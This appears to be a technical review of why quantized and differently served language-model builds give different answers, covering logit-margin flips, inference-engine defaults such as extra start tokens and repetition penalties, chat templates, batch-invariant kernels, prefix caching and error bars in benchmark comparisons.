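| Change to the margin | Flips at *m* = +0.5 | Flips at *m* = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Shrinkage (*c* = 0.8) and noise | 5.5% | 5.5% |
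| Offset (*b* = −0.2) and noise | 11.5% | 0.3% |

Shrinkage makes flips more common on both sides, while an offset pushes answers in one direction.

Khan and Tiwari fitted the linear formula to their encoder at several bit widths. They found a downward shift and growing noise, but hardly any shrinkage.

| Bits per weight | Slope *c* | Offset *b* | Remaining noise (σ) | Decisions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
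| 8 | 1.00 | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| 6 | 0.99 | +0.04 | 0.43 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 1.01 | −0.10 | 0.74 | 2.9% |
| 4 | 1.01 | −0.43 | 1.30 | 5.4% |
| 3 | 0.95 | −1.23 | 2.47 | 15.3% |

At 4 bits the noise was three times as large as the offset. The fit predicted the flip rate on held-out items to within 1.3 points at every bit width. These results show that shrinkage isn't universal, but they come from one small encoder and synthetic questions, so they don't refute a claim about 16 language models.

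Khan and Tiwari measured the margin of whichever option the original model preferred, so a negative offset means that this option's margin fell. Noise alone would cause some of this fall, because the preferred option competes with the best of several others, and random changes tend to raise the maximum of a group. A negative offset therefore does not necessarily mean a shift towards any particular label.

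Other studies also found evidence of shrinkage. Shewale and colleagues estimated a slope of 0.62 for their smallest reward model after plain rounding, although NF4 versions of the larger models had slopes close to 1. *HiFA4* (2026), a study of 4-bit attention arithmetic on Huawei's Ascend chips, reports that direct 4-bit rounding narrowed the gap between the top two logits on two benchmarks. The gap narrowed even on questions that every configuration answered correctly, so accuracy on those questions could not reveal the change.

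Yet allowing for shrinkage did not make flips much easier to predict. When Shewale and colleagues added a slope and an offset to the noise model, its predictions on held-out data improved in only 17 of 30 combinations and got worse in five of the eight that used plain rounding. Felicio found that at positions where the leading token was ahead by less than 1, compression lowered the margin about as often as it raised it, with a median of 50.4% of moves being downward.

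The shrinkage and noise accounts are compatible if shrinkage mostly affects wide margins. A slope of 0.8 reduces a margin of 1 by 0.2, but a margin of 0.05 by only 0.01. Changes to near ties, which produce most of the flips, would therefore still look like symmetric noise. On current evidence, the noise model is the better starting point for explaining flips, possibly with an offset added at 4 bits and below.

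### From flips to rates

Suppose a test contains 200 near ties, of which 100 lean towards refusing and 100 towards complying. If zero-mean noise flips 20% of each group, the 20 flips in each direction cancel and the refusal rate stays the same. If an offset towards complying instead flips 35 of the refusals and only 5 of the compliant answers, the number of refusals falls by 30. Noise can also flip unequal numbers by chance. A larger test would reduce that imbalance as a share of items, but not the effect of the offset.

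Noise can also change a rate when the near ties are unbalanced. If 150 of the 200 lean towards refusing and 50 towards complying, the same 20% flip rate turns 30 refusals into compliant answers and 10 compliant answers into refusals. A net shift therefore doesn't prove a systematic push. An evaluator also needs to know how many near ties there were on each side.

Both patterns appear in the reward-model data. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model in NF4 got 60 pairs wrong that it had previously got right, and 59 right that it had previously got wrong. Its accuracy fell only from 88.41% to 88.38%, even though 4% of its decisions changed. For the smallest Qwen3 model after plain rounding, the counts were 258 and 110, and accuracy fell by five points. Shewale and colleagues attribute such imbalances mainly to the larger number of decisions that were correct before quantization, which made up between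 68% and 84% of those within two σ. Each incorrect decision was more likely to flip than each correct one.

The same quantizer can shift two models in opposite directions. Shewale and colleagues had two 7-billion-parameter judges compare correct solutions with persuasive wrong ones. After NF4 quantization, the Qwen judge got worse on 73 comparisons and better on 35, while the Mistral judge got worse on 61 and better on 125.

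Large changes in socially sensitive behaviour can cancel out in an overall score. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, evaluated 50 quantized models and found that up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased without any change in the overall bias score. Responses the model was uncertain about were 3 to 11 times more likely to change.

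*QuantiBias* (2026) uses the margin model to explain why refusals of overtly harmful requests survived lower precision while bias in open-ended answers got worse. It proposes that safety training gives such refusals wide margins. In the first table, doubling σ raises the flip probability from 16% to 31% at a margin of 0.25, but only from 0.003% to 2.3% at a margin of 1. If the original model declines to endorse nearly all of the biased statements, almost every flip adds an endorsement, so zero-mean noise is enough to raise the endorsement rate. But the explanation depends on how wide the margins are, and some refusals are less secure, as the 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B build with a refusal shift illustrates.

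Margins also help explain which answer replaces the old one. A small disturbance usually makes the runner-up the new answer, and the runner-up is often a mistake the original model sometimes made. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026), a study of models that call software tools, quantization mostly made models invent the same nonexistent tools more often. The frequencies of the invented names at 4 bits and 16 bits had a correlation of 0.97, and only 0.18% of the names at 4 bits were new.

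### One changed token in a long answer

A written answer has a margin at every token, whereas a test that reads a single choice from the logits depends on only one. *Precision on Demand* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) compared 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Qwen3-0.6B on 150 school mathematics problems. In one answer, both versions began "We are told that a candle". The 8-bit version then opened a passage in bold type, while the 4-bit version wrote "melts", with a margin of 0.50. After that, the two versions were continuing different texts, so they could disagree even at steps where rounding alone would not have changed the token.

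If every token has the same probability *p* of flipping, independently of the others, the chance of at least one flip in *L* tokens is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*. With *p* = 0.001, this is about 10% for 100 tokens, 63% for 1,000 and more than 99.99% for 10,000. A build that agrees with its original on 99.9% of tokens would therefore produce a different text for most 1,000-token answers.

The independence assumption is crude because near ties are not evenly distributed. Many tokens, such as the second half of a word, are almost certain, while the start of a sentence may have several equally good options. Khan and colleagues ran both versions on the 8-bit model's text and found that their top-ranked tokens differed at 3.79% of 36,724 steps. If those flips were independent and evenly spread, half of the answers would have diverged within about 18 tokens. When the 4-bit model generated its own answers,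 the median first difference was at token 2, so the opening words were evidently much more likely to flip than the average token.

When flip probability varies between prompts, fewer answers diverge than the average probability would suggest. Suppose half of the prompts have a flip probability of 0.002 per token and the other half have none. The average is 0.001, but only 43% of thousand-token answers would diverge, compared with 63% if every prompt had the average probability. To predict how many answers will change, an evaluator would need to know how flips are distributed across prompts as well as how common they are.

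Widening the margins reduces divergence. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty fine-tuned a small model with a penalty for narrow margins, then compared its answers to mathematics problems at batch sizes of 1 and 32. Token flips fell by 35%, and the share of answers that differed at any point fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. The fine-tuning also lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points, so it changed more than the model's stability.

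A different text may still reach the same conclusion. Shewale and colleagues had original and quantized reward models choose the best of 64 solutions to each mathematics problem. Across six pairs of models, the two versions clearly preferred different solutions for 14.6% to 65.7% of problems, but the final answers differed for only 2.6% to 9.6%. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, most of the written answers diverged almost immediately, yet the 8-bit version solved 64.0% of the problems and the 4-bit version 55.3%, a difference of borderline statistical significance with only 150 problems. An early change has more chances to affect the result in a long chain of reasoning, which may be why Yuan and colleagues found that accuracy varied so widely across GPUs and batch sizes.

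## Aligning prompts, templates and decoding defaults before comparing

Rounding mostly changes which token a model picks when the top candidates are nearly tied. An inference engine can also change answers by giving the model a slightly different prompt or using a different rule to choose the next token. These differences are often larger than the numerical ones, and an evaluator can correct them. They are easy to mistake for effects of quantization because people often run the original model in one program and its 4-bit build in another.

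### One model in six programs

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) measured how much scores differ between engines without quantization. They ran five models of 4 to 30 billion parameters in vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, with Hugging Face's transformers library as the reference. Every model ran in FP16 on one type of GPU, with greedy decoding and one request at a time. The four benchmarks were GSM8K, GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming). Pape and colleagues applied each model's template themselves so that the engines would not format the prompts differently.

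The largest spread was 16.6 percentage points, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on GSM8K.

| GSM8K accuracy (%) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| transformers | 78.47 | 84.23 | 90.83 |
| llama.cpp | 78.24 | 84.15 | 90.45 |
| SGLang | 78.24 | 84.23 | 90.45 |
| vLLM | 78.32 | 83.85 | 90.47 |
| LMDeploy | 73.54 | 84.53 | 90.45 |
| Ollama | 61.87 | 74.30 | 90.75 |

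For each model, the results from the first four programs differ by at most 0.4 points. The large gaps occur with Ollama on two of the models and with LMDeploy on one.

Random flips could not plausibly produce a gap of 16.6 points. The DeepSeek model's answers in Ollama differed from the reference on 27.4% of the questions, or about 361 of 1,319. If each difference had been equally likely to help or hurt, the net change would have had a standard deviation of at most 19 questions, but the net loss was 219 questions.

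The ranking of the five models was more stable than their scores. It matched the transformers ranking in 19 of the 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. The exception was GPQA in LMDeploy, where the DeepSeek model beat Qwen3 4B by 71 correct answers to 70. In transformers, Qwen3 4B led by 71 to 66.

### What caused the gaps

Pape and colleagues then changed one feature of an engine at a time and measured the scores again. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for some of these tests.

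| Engine and change | Llama, GSM8K | DeepSeek, GSM8K | Llama, GPQA | DeepSeek, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama: remove the added start token | +8.3 | +7.4 | +4.6 | +2.0 |
| Ollama: turn off the repetition penalty | +1.7 | +11.7 | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| LMDeploy: remove the added start token | not applicable | +4.7 | not applicable | 0 |
| Ollama: turn off prefix caching | −1.1 | −0.5 | +1.0 | +3.5 |
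| LMDeploy: break ties as PyTorch does | −0.5 | +0.1 | 0 | −3.5 |
| SGLang: turn off CUDA graphs | 0 | 0 | +1.5 | 0 |
| vLLM: turn off CUDA graphs | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The first three rows concern the prompt and the decoding rule. Many models expect a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token at the start of the text, and the templates for Llama and the DeepSeek model already include one. Ollama added a second, even in its "raw" mode. LMDeploy also added a second for the DeepSeek model, and removing it raised that model's GSM8K score to 78.24%, the same score it got in llama.cpp and SGLang. The template for Qwen3 4B has no BOS token, and the fault did not affect that model.

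A repetition penalty lowers the score of tokens that have recently appeared, usually by dividing positive logits by the penalty. With Ollama's former default of 1.1, a leading token's logit would fall from 22 to 20, below a new token at 21. This happens even at temperature 0, so a greedy run can choose a token other than the one the model scored highest. The drop of 2 is more than twenty times the typical change in margin that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found from batching in BF16. Worked solutions in mathematics have to repeat numbers and variable names, which may be why the penalty hurt GSM8K results so much.

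The effects of the two Ollama fixes add up to 10.0 points for Llama on GSM8K, almost exactly its 9.9-point gap to transformers. For the DeepSeek model they add up to 19.0 points, more than its 16.6-point gap, so they probably overlap. Pape and colleagues never applied both fixes at once, so the size of any remaining gap is unknown.

The other rows are numerical. With prefix caching, the engine reuses stored results when a prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one. It then processes the prompt in pieces, which changes the order of addition. CUDA graphs record a series of GPU operations so the software can replay them quickly. Tie-breaking matters when two tokens have identical FP16 logits. PyTorch, the library underneath transformers, takes the token with the lower number in the vocabulary, while LMDeploy's kernel picks one arbitrarily.

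None of the numerical changes pushed scores consistently up or down. The largest score changes were 3.5 points on GPQA, or seven of its 198 questions. If 50 answers switched between right and wrong at random, the net change would have a standard deviation of about seven questions. The CUDA graph effects were 1.5 points, or three questions. The only reversal in the model ranking also depended on arbitrary choices between tied tokens. When LMDeploy used PyTorch's rule for ties, Qwen3 4B led again, by 69 to 64.

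A fault in the prompt or decoding rule should persist when the hardware changes, and the fault in Ollama did. In Ollama, the DeepSeek model scored 61.9% on an H100 GPU and 61.7% on an L40.

The DeepSeek model's attack success rate on JailbreakBench, a set of adversarial requests, also varied by 8.9 points between engines. Pape and colleagues investigated causes only on GSM8K and GPQA, so the extra BOS token and the penalty may account for part of this difference too. The difference is therefore weak evidence that rounding in the engine makes a model less safe.

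### How much of the variation comes from defaults?

Masoudian and colleagues repeated their five-framework test, reported earlier for greedy decoding, under three other generation modes. For each model and benchmark, they computed the variance of the score across the five frameworks, then averaged these variances. The last column shows each mode's increase divided by the final figure, 0.00190.

| Generation mode | Settings | Variance | Share of final variance |
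|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Greedy decoding, at most 256 new tokens | 0.00074 | 39% |
| Fix | Sampling with the same parameters everywhere | 0.00112 | 20% |
| Token=256 | Each framework's own sampling defaults, same length limit | 0.00118 | 3% |
| Default | Each framework's own defaults, including length | 0.00190 | 38% |

Masoudian and colleagues attribute 39% of the variance to the framework and 61% to sampling and default settings. Their finer breakdown suggests that the output limit matters about as much as the framework. By default, vLLM stopped after 16 new tokens and the Hugging Face frameworks after 20, while Ollama had no limit. A two-sentence answer would therefore be complete only in Ollama.

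These shares depend on the order of the steps, because each share counts only the variance that its step adds to that of the earlier steps. If the study had changed the length limits first, under greedy decoding, that step might have received a different share. Masoudian and colleagues acknowledge that the shares are not an exact causal decomposition, because the framework and the generation settings can interact.

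The 39% also doesn't come only from numerical differences. LangChain, one of the five frameworks, ran the same model object as the baseline, yet its average Llama score differed from the baseline's by 0.049. Masoudian and colleagues attribute that gap to prompt handling. Ollama's gap for Llama was slightly larger and may come from its separately converted model file, its template or its tokenizer, but the study's results can't show how much each contributed.

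Masoudian and colleagues attribute the gap between vLLM and the baseline for Qwen2.5-1.5B to vLLM's kernels, but it may come partly from a repetition penalty. Qwen's own configuration sets a penalty of 1.1, which the Hugging Face frameworks apply by default and vLLM did not. The settings listed for the greedy mode do not include this penalty. Llama and Gemma have no such penalty in their configurations, and vLLM agreed almost exactly with the baseline for both. When the Fix mode set the penalty to 1.1 everywhere, Qwen's average gap across all frameworks on factual benchmarks fell from 0.0168 to 0.0074. The penalty is unlikely to explain everything, since vLLM still differed significantly from the baseline on eight metrics in that mode. Rerunning the greedy mode with the penalty at 1.0 everywhere would show how much of the gap comes from the kernels.

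### Templates

A chat template turns a conversation into the single text that the model reads and marks where each turn begins and ends. It may also add text. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) prints the templates of two model families. Dream-7B's template inserts a system message telling the model that it is a helpful assistant, and LLaDA-8B's inserts no system message.

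According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), a missing newline or a trailing space can significantly degrade a model after reinforcement learning. Templates can also affect measures of behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) tested how well gpt-oss-20b distinguishes test prompts from ordinary use, and obtained substantially higher peak scores with Hugging Face's default template than with two alternatives.

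Aligning templates means using the same template for every build of a model, though different models can keep their own. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) compares four sizes of one model family. The text that opens the model's turn takes 10 tokens in the two "E-series" models and 14 in the other two. The study kept each model's own template because another template would have used a format absent from that model's training. The BOS token setting should likewise be chosen for each model and kept the same across its builds, since open models follow no common practice on it (*What Makes Position Zero Special?*, 2026).

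### The alignment procedure

The first step is to send token IDs instead of text. The evaluator applies the model's template once, converts the result to tokens, saves the list and sends it to every engine. An engine that receives text may add tokens when it converts it. According to vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server*, the completions endpoint adds special tokens such as BOS to text prompts by default, whereas the chat endpoint leaves this to the template. Sending templated text to the completions endpoint can therefore produce two BOS tokens. For llama.cpp, the documentation change *server : clarify some items in the readme (#5957)* lists a setting in the model file's metadata among the conditions for adding BOS to a text prompt, so the result can depend on the file.

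When an interface accepts only text, the evaluator can compare the engine's reported prompt token count with the length of the saved list. If the engine adds its own BOS token, the evaluator should remove the one in the text.

The evaluator then sets the decoding configuration, which for a greedy comparison means a temperature of 0, a repetition penalty of 1, and presence and frequency penalties of 0. The evaluator also sets explicit values for the stop tokens, the maximum output length and the context length (the total number of tokens the engine will handle). Sampled runs also require matching values for top-k and top-p, which limit sampling to the most probable tokens.

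Omitting a parameter can have different effects even within one engine. In Masoudian and colleagues' tests, vLLM did not apply the model's recommended settings and sampled at a temperature of 1.0. But according to vLLM's server documentation, the server applies the model's *generation_config.json* file by default, and *OpenAI API chat/completions endpoint* describes the same behaviour in Intel's OpenVINO server. If that file sets top-k to 1, only the most likely token can be sampled, so raising the temperature has no effect.

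Before running the full test, the evaluator should compare the scores for the first generated token on a few dozen prompts. Neither engine has produced any text yet, so an earlier token cannot have caused a difference. With the same weights and number format, the log-probabilities should nearly match. In most of Pape and colleagues' configurations, the typical difference for the top token was below 0.01 as long as the generated texts still agreed. A much larger difference on nearly every prompt suggests that the engines are using different prompts or files. The check may miss a repetition penalty, which can affect more tokens later in the answer. Scoring a long fixed text in both engines covers more positions, and vLLM can return log-probabilities for prompt tokens.

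A quantized build's scores will differ from the original's even when everything else matches, so it is best to check the engines with the same unquantized model first, then run both builds in one engine where possible. For example, llama.cpp can use the same template and defaults to run a 16-bit GGUF file and a Q4_K_M file made from it.

The last check is to record the number of tokens in each answer and whether the model stopped by itself or reached the token limit. On GPQA, the DeepSeek model's answers in Ollama were on average more than 9,000 tokens shorter than the reference answers. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have seen a six-point drop, but not how much the reasoning had changed.

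Overlong answers can indicate a problem with stop tokens. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (Yang, Yu et al., 2026) lists the stop tokens that several model families declare. The Qwen3 base models declare one and the post-trained versions declare two. In the paper's training experiments, a Qwen3 base model often reached the correct answer early and then repeated itself until it hit the length limit. Adding the second stop token to the engine's list did not help, because the model almost never produced that token. Long answers can therefore come from the model as well as the configuration, so the evaluator has to check which stop token, if any, the model produces.

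Inputs can also be truncated. Ollama's *Modelfile Reference* lists a default context window of 2,048 tokens, which a prompt with several worked examples can exceed. Until version 0.40.16 in November 2026, one of Ollama's endpoints silently truncated inputs by default, according to Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026).

Each fault leaves a different pattern in the results.

| Fault | How it shows in the data |
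|---|---|
| Extra or missing BOS token | The prompt length is off by one, and first-token scores differ on nearly every prompt. Models without a BOS token in their template are unaffected. |
| Different template or added system message | The prompt length is usually off by the same number of tokens on every item, and first-token scores differ throughout. |
| Repetition penalty | First-token scores may match, but answers diverge at words or numbers that have already appeared. Long worked answers suffer most. |
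| Output limit too low | Many answers have exactly the maximum length and lack a conclusion. |
| Truncated prompt | Only long prompts do worse, and the engine reports fewer prompt tokens than the evaluator sent. |
| Wrong stop token | Answers continue past a complete solution, often with repetition, until they reach the limit. |
| Numerical differences alone | First-token scores nearly match. Flips occur mostly at near ties and go in both directions. |

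### When a score of zero means that the model never ran

An engine may also refuse a request. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, tested whether small models could produce valid tool calls, which are structured instructions to run a function such as opening a file. Ollama rejected every request that offered tools to Phi-3 or Gemma-3 because its templates marked those models as not supporting tools. The test software recorded the error message as the model's reply, so a simple count would have given both models 0%. When given the same model files, llama.cpp accepted the requests. With its default options, vLLM refused such requests for both models tested in it, while SGLang accepted them but returned the calls as plain text.

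When Tang and Zheng described the tools in the prompt instead, Gemma-3-4B produced a valid call in every turn where it replied. Llama-3.2-3B did worse with this text format, scoring 44% compared with 60% for its native tool format, but it reached 82% with both together.

Before accepting a score of zero, an evaluator should therefore check for refused or empty requests, and then whether the engine can parse the model's tool calls. Tang and Zheng recommend logging these failures separately from the model's answers. Refusal tests need the same care, because software that counts every reply without harmful content as a refusal would give a model that never ran a perfect safety score.

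Tang and Zheng also distinguish between comparing models and evaluating a complete system. Comparing models, or two builds, requires the same interface and settings for each. Someone who wants to know what Ollama's users get should keep its defaults and record the version, because the defaults change. Ollama's current reference lists a repetition penalty of 1.0, which means no penalty, so anyone who repeats Pape and colleagues' test today with default settings would be testing a different system.

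## Measuring how far one build disagrees with itself

Even when the prompts, templates and decoding rules match, a build may answer the same request differently from one run to the next. Thinking Machines sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at token 103, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

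Until an evaluator knows how much one build's results on a given test vary between runs, any difference between two builds could be that same variation.

### Why greedy decoding still varies

Thinking Machines rejects the common explanation that a GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order. The finishing order affects results only if kernels use atomic adds, in which each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes. A language model normally generates text without atomic adds, using kernels that combine partial sums in an order the program fixes in advance.

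The variation comes from the other requests in the batch, which can change the order of addition and so flip a near tie. The server is deterministic given its full set of requests, but a user who repeats a request may get a different answer because the other requests have changed.

*Factorized Context Attention* (2026) reports a small test of both halves of this argument on Qwen3-4B. Repeating a run in batches of 8 reproduced every score exactly, but switching from batches of 8 to single requests changed five or six of 225 answers. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on an SGLang server and got different answers to 33 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K.

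A quick check can easily miss the effect of batching, because the effect can depend on batch size and text length. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one prompt that Qwen3-8B answered alone and in four kinds of batch. A batch of 8 identical prompts changed the answer from token 58 onward, but batches of 32 and 128 did not. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching disturbed about 55% of steps in a small model with 256-token texts, and none with 512-token texts.

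No batch size is generally safest. Yuan and colleagues found that token probabilities varied more in smaller batches, but Fu, Martínez and colleagues found in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) that they varied more in larger ones. The two studies used different hardware and different ranges of batch size.

Fu and colleagues repeated each test 50 times and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens as well as the text. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, while roughly 1% varied by as much as 5 points. The large changes occurred at probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9. The logits varied by similar amounts at all probabilities, so the pattern comes from softmax. With two candidate tokens, a small change in the difference between their logits changes the probability *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*) times as much. A change of 0.1 moves a probability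 of 0.5 by 2.5 points, but a probability of 0.99 by 0.1 points.

The disturbance was also similar in size across four types of GPU and across Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues conclude that some models are less stable than others mainly because they produce more uncertain tokens or longer answers. They suggest that an evaluator could estimate a model's sensitivity from the token probabilities in a single run.

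### What batch-invariant kernels hold fixed

A batch-invariant kernel adds up the numbers for one request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. Thinking Machines identifies three operations that need such a kernel because they involve sums.

Normalisation rescales each token's activations using the average of their squares. The simplest method gives each token's row of activations to one GPU core, which adds the squares in a fixed order. When the batch has fewer rows than the GPU has cores, a fast kernel splits each row among several cores and combines the partial sums. A batch-invariant kernel keeps one core per row, even when this leaves some cores idle.

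Matrix multiplication has the same problem. When the batch is small, a fast kernel may split long sums, and it may also use different hardware instructions, which can add numbers in a different order. Using one kernel configuration for every batch size fixes this. In Thinking Machines' test, it reduced speed by about 20% compared with NVIDIA's standard library.

Attention, the operation in which each token draws on earlier ones, is harder to make batch-invariant because its sums run over the tokens in the text. Suppose a kernel processes text in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens already in the KV cache and 48 new ones. If it handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If it handles all 128 together, it needs only four blocks, so the additions are grouped differently. A batch-invariant kernel therefore puts the new keys and values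 into the cache first, then processes old and new entries together.

Long texts also require splitting the attention sum among cores. A typical kernel chooses the number of splits based on how many cores are free, so it might divide 1,000 tokens into four splits of 250. A batch-invariant kernel has to fix the size of each split instead. With a fixed size of 256, the same 1,000 tokens become three splits of 256 and one of 232, and the boundaries stay in the same places however busy the GPU is.

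Even if every kernel is batch-invariant, the choice of kernel also has to be independent of the batch. Xin and colleagues point out that an engine may choose between several kernels according to the number of tokens in the batch. Two batch-invariant kernels may round the same sum differently.

*How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (2026) presents evidence that the choice of kernels matters more than batch size. When two runs of Qwen3-8B used the same stored kernel choices, 99.3% of their token log-probabilities agreed, even though one run handled 8 sequences at a time and the other 256. Runs with different kernel choices disagreed much more.

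### Deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang

vLLM and SGLang now both offer batch-invariant inference, which is off by default. vLLM users turn it on by setting the environment variable VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT to 1, and SGLang has a flag for its deterministic mode. According to Xin and colleagues, both modes work by keeping one conservative kernel for each operation.

The most thorough test of the vLLM mode is Rane's *Exact on Paper* (2026), which used 3,380 questions and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. With default kernels, restarting the engine changed about a quarter of the texts. With batch-invariant kernels, three restarts and two shuffled request orders gave identical text on every question. So did seven changes to the server's settings, including prefix caching and speculative decoding, in which a method needing little compute drafts several tokens for the model to check. With default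 kernels, the same changes could alter a result. In one mathematics problem, turning on prefix caching inserted a single word almost halfway through the solution, and the final answer changed from 26, which was correct, to 13.

The mode also works under concurrent traffic. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) describes a test in which eight senders submitted 70 prompts at once to Gemma 4 31B. With the mode on, all 350 outputs matched those from requests sent one at a time. With it off, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts, and the model's final label varied on 5.

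The guarantee of batch-invariant mode depends on the model, the hardware and the engine version. In the same study, Qwen3.8-27B could not run in this mode. Blagojevich and Sunderland cite a vLLM bug report in which greedy output changed between restarts even with the mode on, because one kernel timed different ways of summing and chose one based on the result. Rane warns that in another version or on another GPU, a feature could fall back on a kernel whose output depends on the batch. The evaluator should therefore test the mode on the actual setup, with restarts and mixed traffic.

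Estimates of the cost in speed differ enormously.

| Test | Cost of determinism |
|---|---|
| Thinking Machines: 1,000 short answers from Qwen3-8B on one GPU | 55 seconds, or 42 with a better attention kernel, compared with 26 by default |
| Rane: a 4-billion-parameter model on a consumer GPU, vLLM | About 4% slower |
| *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?*: 32 concurrent requests on a GH200 GPU, vLLM | 45% lower throughput |
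| Xin and colleagues: two larger models on four H100 GPUs, vLLM | 2.83 to 10.3 times the delay per output token |
| Xin and colleagues: the same models and GPUs, SGLang | 1.59 to 6.34 times the delay per output token |

The penalty is clearly much larger on Xin and colleagues' multi-GPU servers than in Rane's test, even though the rows measure different things and Rane's GPU was also running other jobs. The penalty may be temporary, because Xin and colleagues' system keeps the faster kernels and holds constant only the values through which the batch affects which kernel is chosen. Its typical delay was within 12% of the default's.

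Another approach is to keep the ordinary kernels and give them batches of the same shape every time. *BlockLock* (2026) reports bit-for-bit identical output from this method.

### The cache as a hidden input

Sending one request at a time removes the influence of other requests in the batch, but earlier requests can still affect the answer. Patodiya (2026), in *Same Request, Different Answer*, ran 80 multi-step tasks with tools in llama.cpp and vLLM, using greedy decoding and a batch size of one. When the engines recomputed every prompt from the beginning, a second run reproduced every token and log-probability in all ten configurations.

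With prefix caching turned on, between 36% and 91% of the tasks took a different course.

By itself, this would make cached runs differ from uncached runs but still be repeatable. In llama.cpp, however, cached runs also differed from each other. The program has a second cache that stores whole conversations and looks for one that begins like the new request, so what it finds depends on the server's history. Patodiya tested a 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-7B on 80 tasks and then repeated the run. With this cache at its default setting, the results of 31 tasks changed. With it turned off, only the first task's result changed, and that task had started from an empty cache. When Patodiya restored the same cache state before each test, every result repeated.

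To make a test repeatable, the evaluator can disable both kinds of reuse with llama.cpp's *cache_prompt* and *--cache-ram* options. Clearing the cache between runs is less reliable. Patodiya found that the erase command reported success but left the stored data in place.

Caching can also distort a comparison between number formats. Across ten server histories, cache reuse changed the course of 37.4% of the tasks for the 16-bit build and 82.5% for Q4_K_M. Patodiya then expanded the 4-bit weights into a 16-bit file and ran them through the 16-bit kernels. This left the rounded values almost unchanged, but the divergence rate was no longer detectably different from the 16-bit build's. The extra instability therefore came mainly from the kernels that process 4-bit weights rather than from the rounded weights.

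### Twelve settings and three number formats

The 9-point spread that Yuan and colleagues found on the AIME problems comes from a larger study of benchmark scores. They ran two reasoning models and two ordinary chat models in vLLM on five sets of mathematics and programming problems, always with greedy decoding. Each model ran on two types of GPU (L40S and A100), with two or four GPUs and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. That makes 12 settings, which they tested in BF16, FP16 and FP32. (The paper now also has the title *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.)

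The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 settings, in percentage points, for two of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark and format | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, BF16 | 4.60 | 9.15 | 1.92 | 1.71 |
| AIME 2024, FP16 | 6.00 | 5.74 | 1.30 | 0 |
| AIME 2024, FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
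| MATH500, BF16 | 1.59 | 1.04 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| MATH500, FP16 | 0.73 | 1.12 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| MATH500, FP32 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0 |

The study's best-known result, 9.15 points, is large largely because AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so it corresponds to fewer than three questions. On the A100 GPUs, for example, the model solved between 11 and 16 problems in BF16. On MATH500, which has 500 questions, the standard deviation of 1.04 points corresponds to about five questions.

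Twelve runs also give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, with an error of about a fifth. For this model, the standard deviation was 11.8 points across the six runs on L40S GPUs and 5.4 across the six on A100s. The figure of 9.15 should not be treated as a general constant for BF16 or for this model.

The answers varied much more than the scores. In BF16, almost every MATH500 answer from the two reasoning models differed at some point from one setting to another. For the Qwen-based reasoning model, the first difference came on average at token 65 in BF16, token 395 in FP16 and token 1,826 in FP32. The length of its AIME answers had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens in BF16 and 6,000 in FP16, but did not vary in FP32. Researchers who claim to have shortened a model's reasoning therefore need to check that the reduction exceeds this variation.

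FP32 makes flips much rarer but doesn't eliminate them. In FP32, 30% of the Llama-based reasoning model's answers to the hardest programming problems still differed somewhere. Its accuracy on those problems varied by only half a percentage point, since most changes didn't affect the result.

Running everything in FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one layer at a time, just before the multiplication that needs them. This uses 34% less memory than full FP32. With either full FP32 or LayerCast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 13 AIME problems in each of the six settings on the A100s.

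### Error bars

A score can also vary with the choice of questions and, when the evaluator samples answers, with the random draws during decoding. Suppose a build answers 80% of 200 questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74.5% to 85.5%.

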